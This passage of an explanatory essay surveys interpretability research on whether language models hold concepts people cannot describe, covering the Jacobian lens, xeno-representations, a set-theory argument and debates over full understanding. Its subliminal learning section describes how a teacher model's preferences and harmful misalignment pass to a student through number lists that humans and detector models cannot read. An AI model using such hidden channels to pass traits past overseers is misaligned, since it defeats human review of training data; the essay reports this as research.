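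None of these percentages measures how much of a model's knowledge people understand. An SAE could reproduce an activation perfectly using patterns that nobody can interpret. The part it fails to reproduce might be mostly noise, or it might contain something small but essential.

### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example of activity that is small but essential. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for the parts of an activation that could lead a model to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

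Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a slight change in the activation at one layer affects the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. If *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*, they calculate

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub>],

averaged over all tokens *t*, all tokens *t*′ from *t* onwards, and a thousand texts. The averaging picks out a general readiness to say a word, instead of the effect in one particular sentence. Combining *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone can then read an activation as a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

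One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

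The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance of the activations. Even in the activity that represents a single concept, it typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent. But changing it had a large effect when the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Changing the J-space part of the activity put their chosen replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while changing the rest by an equal amount did so in only 5 per cent.

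### What lies outside the J-space

Experiments suggest that the 90 per cent of a language model's activity that might seem inexpressible is something more ordinary. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

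In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a certain width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the numbers in the J-space did not affect where the line ended. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

Suppressing the J-space had little effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether a review was favourable, or found an answer in a given passage. The strongest suppression made it nearly unable to answer questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

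People have words, such as "Spanish" and "line length", for much of what lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that most SAE features lie outside it, but that these are mainly features for low-level grammar and bookkeeping. A researcher may therefore find it easy to describe a representation that the model cannot report, just as linguists can describe grammatical rules that most speakers follow but cannot state.

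The lens cannot show whether there are also features that nobody could describe. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can display a concept only through existing words or pieces of words. If a model used a concept that has no word, the lens might produce a puzzling mixture of words or nothing recognisable. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens incomplete, partly because many familiar concepts take more than one token to write.

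### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask in *Xeno-Interpretability* whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call such distinctions xeno-representations.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can find a representation without knowing what it means. For example, researchers might discover a direction in a model's activations that is active in a stable set of situations, and that has consistent effects when they strengthen or weaken it. They could then give it a number, measure it and study its effects. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for cases where this kind of evidence is strong but every attempt at a description is vague or keeps changing.

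One hypothetical example in the paper is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call this "a surprise that makes you revise what came before". The model's category might be more exact, with boundaries that correspond to no human idea. All the other xeno-representations in the paper are also hypothetical.

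Pierucci and colleagues attribute the lack of real examples of features without a human name partly to how researchers search. Many methods begin with a human concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for something in the model that matches it. Even sparse autoencoders, which don't begin with a concept, are usually judged by whether people can label the features they find. This criticism is fair, and it means that the familiarity of most published features is only weak evidence that models contain no unfamiliar ones, though the criticism isn't evidence that unfamiliar ones exist.

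The definition also leaves open whether people could learn a distinction for which nobody has a concept today. If they could, it would not be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. Pierucci and colleagues say they mean something stronger than ideas people would understand once they heard them. But they also hope that research will progress from locating xeno-representations to partially translating them and, where possible, eventually understanding them.

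### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with an argument from set theory. Let *Z* be the set of all states that a model's activation can be in. A property of the activation, such as "the model is representing Paris", picks out some of these states, so they treat every subset of *Z* as a possible property. If the numbers in an activation can take any value on a continuous scale, *Z* is infinite. Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members, so an infinite set has too many subsets to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite descriptions can be numbered this way, by listing them in order of length and then alphabetically. Some properties must therefore have no finite description.

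The proof is correct but shows very little about language models, because it applies to anything whose state can vary continuously. The temperature of a cup of tea also has more possible properties than there are descriptions. This doesn't put tea beyond human understanding, because nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of temperatures that are irrelevant to how tea behaves.

Real models are also finite. If a computer stores each of the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma activation with 16 bits, the activation has at most 2<sup>36,864</sup> states. It can then have only finitely many properties, and each can be described by a finite list of the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the list may be far too long for scientists to use. This reply replaces the distinction between describable and indescribable properties with one between short and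 long descriptions.

Any property a model actually uses can be described, however strange it is. A description can give the model's weights, a direction in one layer and the level of activity at which the property counts as present, instead of a list of states. For a model with two billion 16-bit weights, the weights take 32 billion bits, and the direction and level add only a few pages.

But a description of 32 billion bits would fill more than six thousand books, so it is enough only on the weak reading of "in principle". Counting cannot determine whether a surveyable description exists. Pierucci and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether trained models contain xeno-representations, so they do not claim that the set theory answers it.

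### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of random-looking numbers and threw away any answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

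The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect. The method also worked for other animals and for trees. In a more worrying version, earlier training on insecure computer code had made the teacher give harmful answers. A student trained on this teacher's numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students in the control groups.

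People who looked at the numbers saw nothing about owls, and language models asked to detect the preference could not do so reliably. The student had to train on the lists to acquire the preference; reading them in a prompt was not enough. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different kinds of model, although GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began training from the same initial weights, could influence each other.

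A theorem in the paper helps to explain why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights, and that the teacher's training changes them by a small step *a*. For an input *x*, let *J*<sub>x</sub> be the matrix that shows how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then changes by about *J*<sub>x</sub>*a*. If the student trains to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, gradient descent moves its weights in the direction

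*b* = E[*J*<sub>x</sub><sup>T</sup>*J*<sub>x</sub>*a*],

where T means that the rows and columns of the matrix change places. To see how well the two steps agree, multiply them together:

*a* · *b* = E[‖*J*<sub>x</sub>*a*‖<sup>2</sup>] ≥ 0.

An average of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher took the step that most quickly improved its performance on some task, a small enough step by the student will also improve performance on that task, unless *a* · *b* is zero. The inputs *x* can be anything, including lists of numbers. With different starting weights, the student has a different matrix from the teacher, and the guarantee no longer holds.

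Cloud and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They gave a small network three extra outputs unrelated to digits, and trained its other outputs to recognise digits. They then trained a second network with the same starting weights to copy only the three extra outputs, using only images of random noise. The second network recognised more than half of a set of real digits.

The theorem covers one small training step, whereas the owl student took many. It also assumes that the student copies the teacher's exact outputs, but the owl student was trained only on the numbers the teacher happened to produce. Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues investigated this gap between theorem and experiment. They traced most of the effect to the small share of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced something different. When the student's training skipped these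 tokens, most of the effect disappeared.

The experiment gives evidence both for and against the argument about learning and understanding. It fits premise 1, since the lists must have contained a pattern, though the pattern was regular only for a learner with particular starting weights. People cannot see this pattern, much as they cannot see the patterns that let networks learn from apparently mislabelled photographs. But they can state a theorem about why such patterns exist, and find the tokens that carry most of the information. They understand the preference itself and how it passes from one model to the other, but would still need the model to tell which numbers mean "owl".

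### Whether to aim for full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether a complete account of a language model is a sensible goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that it is not. They point out that years of work on several methods have produced little of practical use, and doubt that anyone could condense a terabyte-sized model into a summary short enough for a person to grasp. They also argue that complex systems such as the weather seldom reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that scientists study them at a higher level instead of following every molecule. They recommend studying how whole patterns of activity in a model represent concepts, without first explaining the individual parts.

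Their argument counts against the strong reading of premise 3 if "understand" means grasping the complete mechanism. It leaves open the possibility of understanding models at a coarser level, which they consider the better approach. The lack of results is also weaker evidence than they suggest, because the field is young and language models have changed rapidly.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has moved towards a similar position. In March 2025, his team at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intentions in users' messages, and made SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team said it was turning from complete reverse-engineering to safety problems on which it could measure progress. This is a judgement about how best to use researchers' time. Even if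 a model is fully understandable in principle, understanding it might take decades and not be worth the time.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His reasoning resembles a programmer's view of debugging. A programmer who makes an error go away without finding its cause can't be sure when it will return or predict where else the cause will matter. As evidence of recent progress, Gao pointed to small language models that he and his colleagues had trained, in which nearly all the weights were zero. In one, a handful of units and a single attention component were enough to determine whether a quotation in program code should close with a single or a double mark. On average, the set of parts needed for a task was about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability.

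These models show that training can produce mechanisms a person can follow, but needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models with the same ability. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone can understand the models people use.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By this standard, a researcher could partly understand an unnamed representation if they knew what it did. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory that describes training and its results through broad statistics, as physics describes a gas. They attribute the difficulty to complexity,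 since researchers can measure every weight and activation. They also say that a good theory should leave things out. Such a theory could succeed completely without explaining what a particular feature in a particular model means.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose inventing words for concepts that models use but people have not named. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that new words could help each communicate concepts to the other. A useful word would have to be general enough to apply to more than a few cases but detailed enough to be informative.

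To test the idea, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the list of numbers that represents this word, using examples of the behaviour it should stand for. One such word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. In both cases, the researchers taught a human concept to a machine. For premise 3, the relevant task is teaching a machine's concepts to people, which is much harder. It is easy to name a direction in a model's activations, but people also have to learn when the name applies, and they could know the name without understanding the concept. A name may not be necessary either, since the grandmasters may have learned a concept without having one for it.

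Later in 2025, Hewitt, Kim and others asked models to explain what the new words meant. They checked each explanation by giving it to the model in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations worked even though they made little sense to people. For a word that stood for very short answers, a model offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking for a "lack" answer made its replies much shorter. A person can quickly learn this use of "lack" and predict its effect, but the experiment does not explain why the word has this effect.
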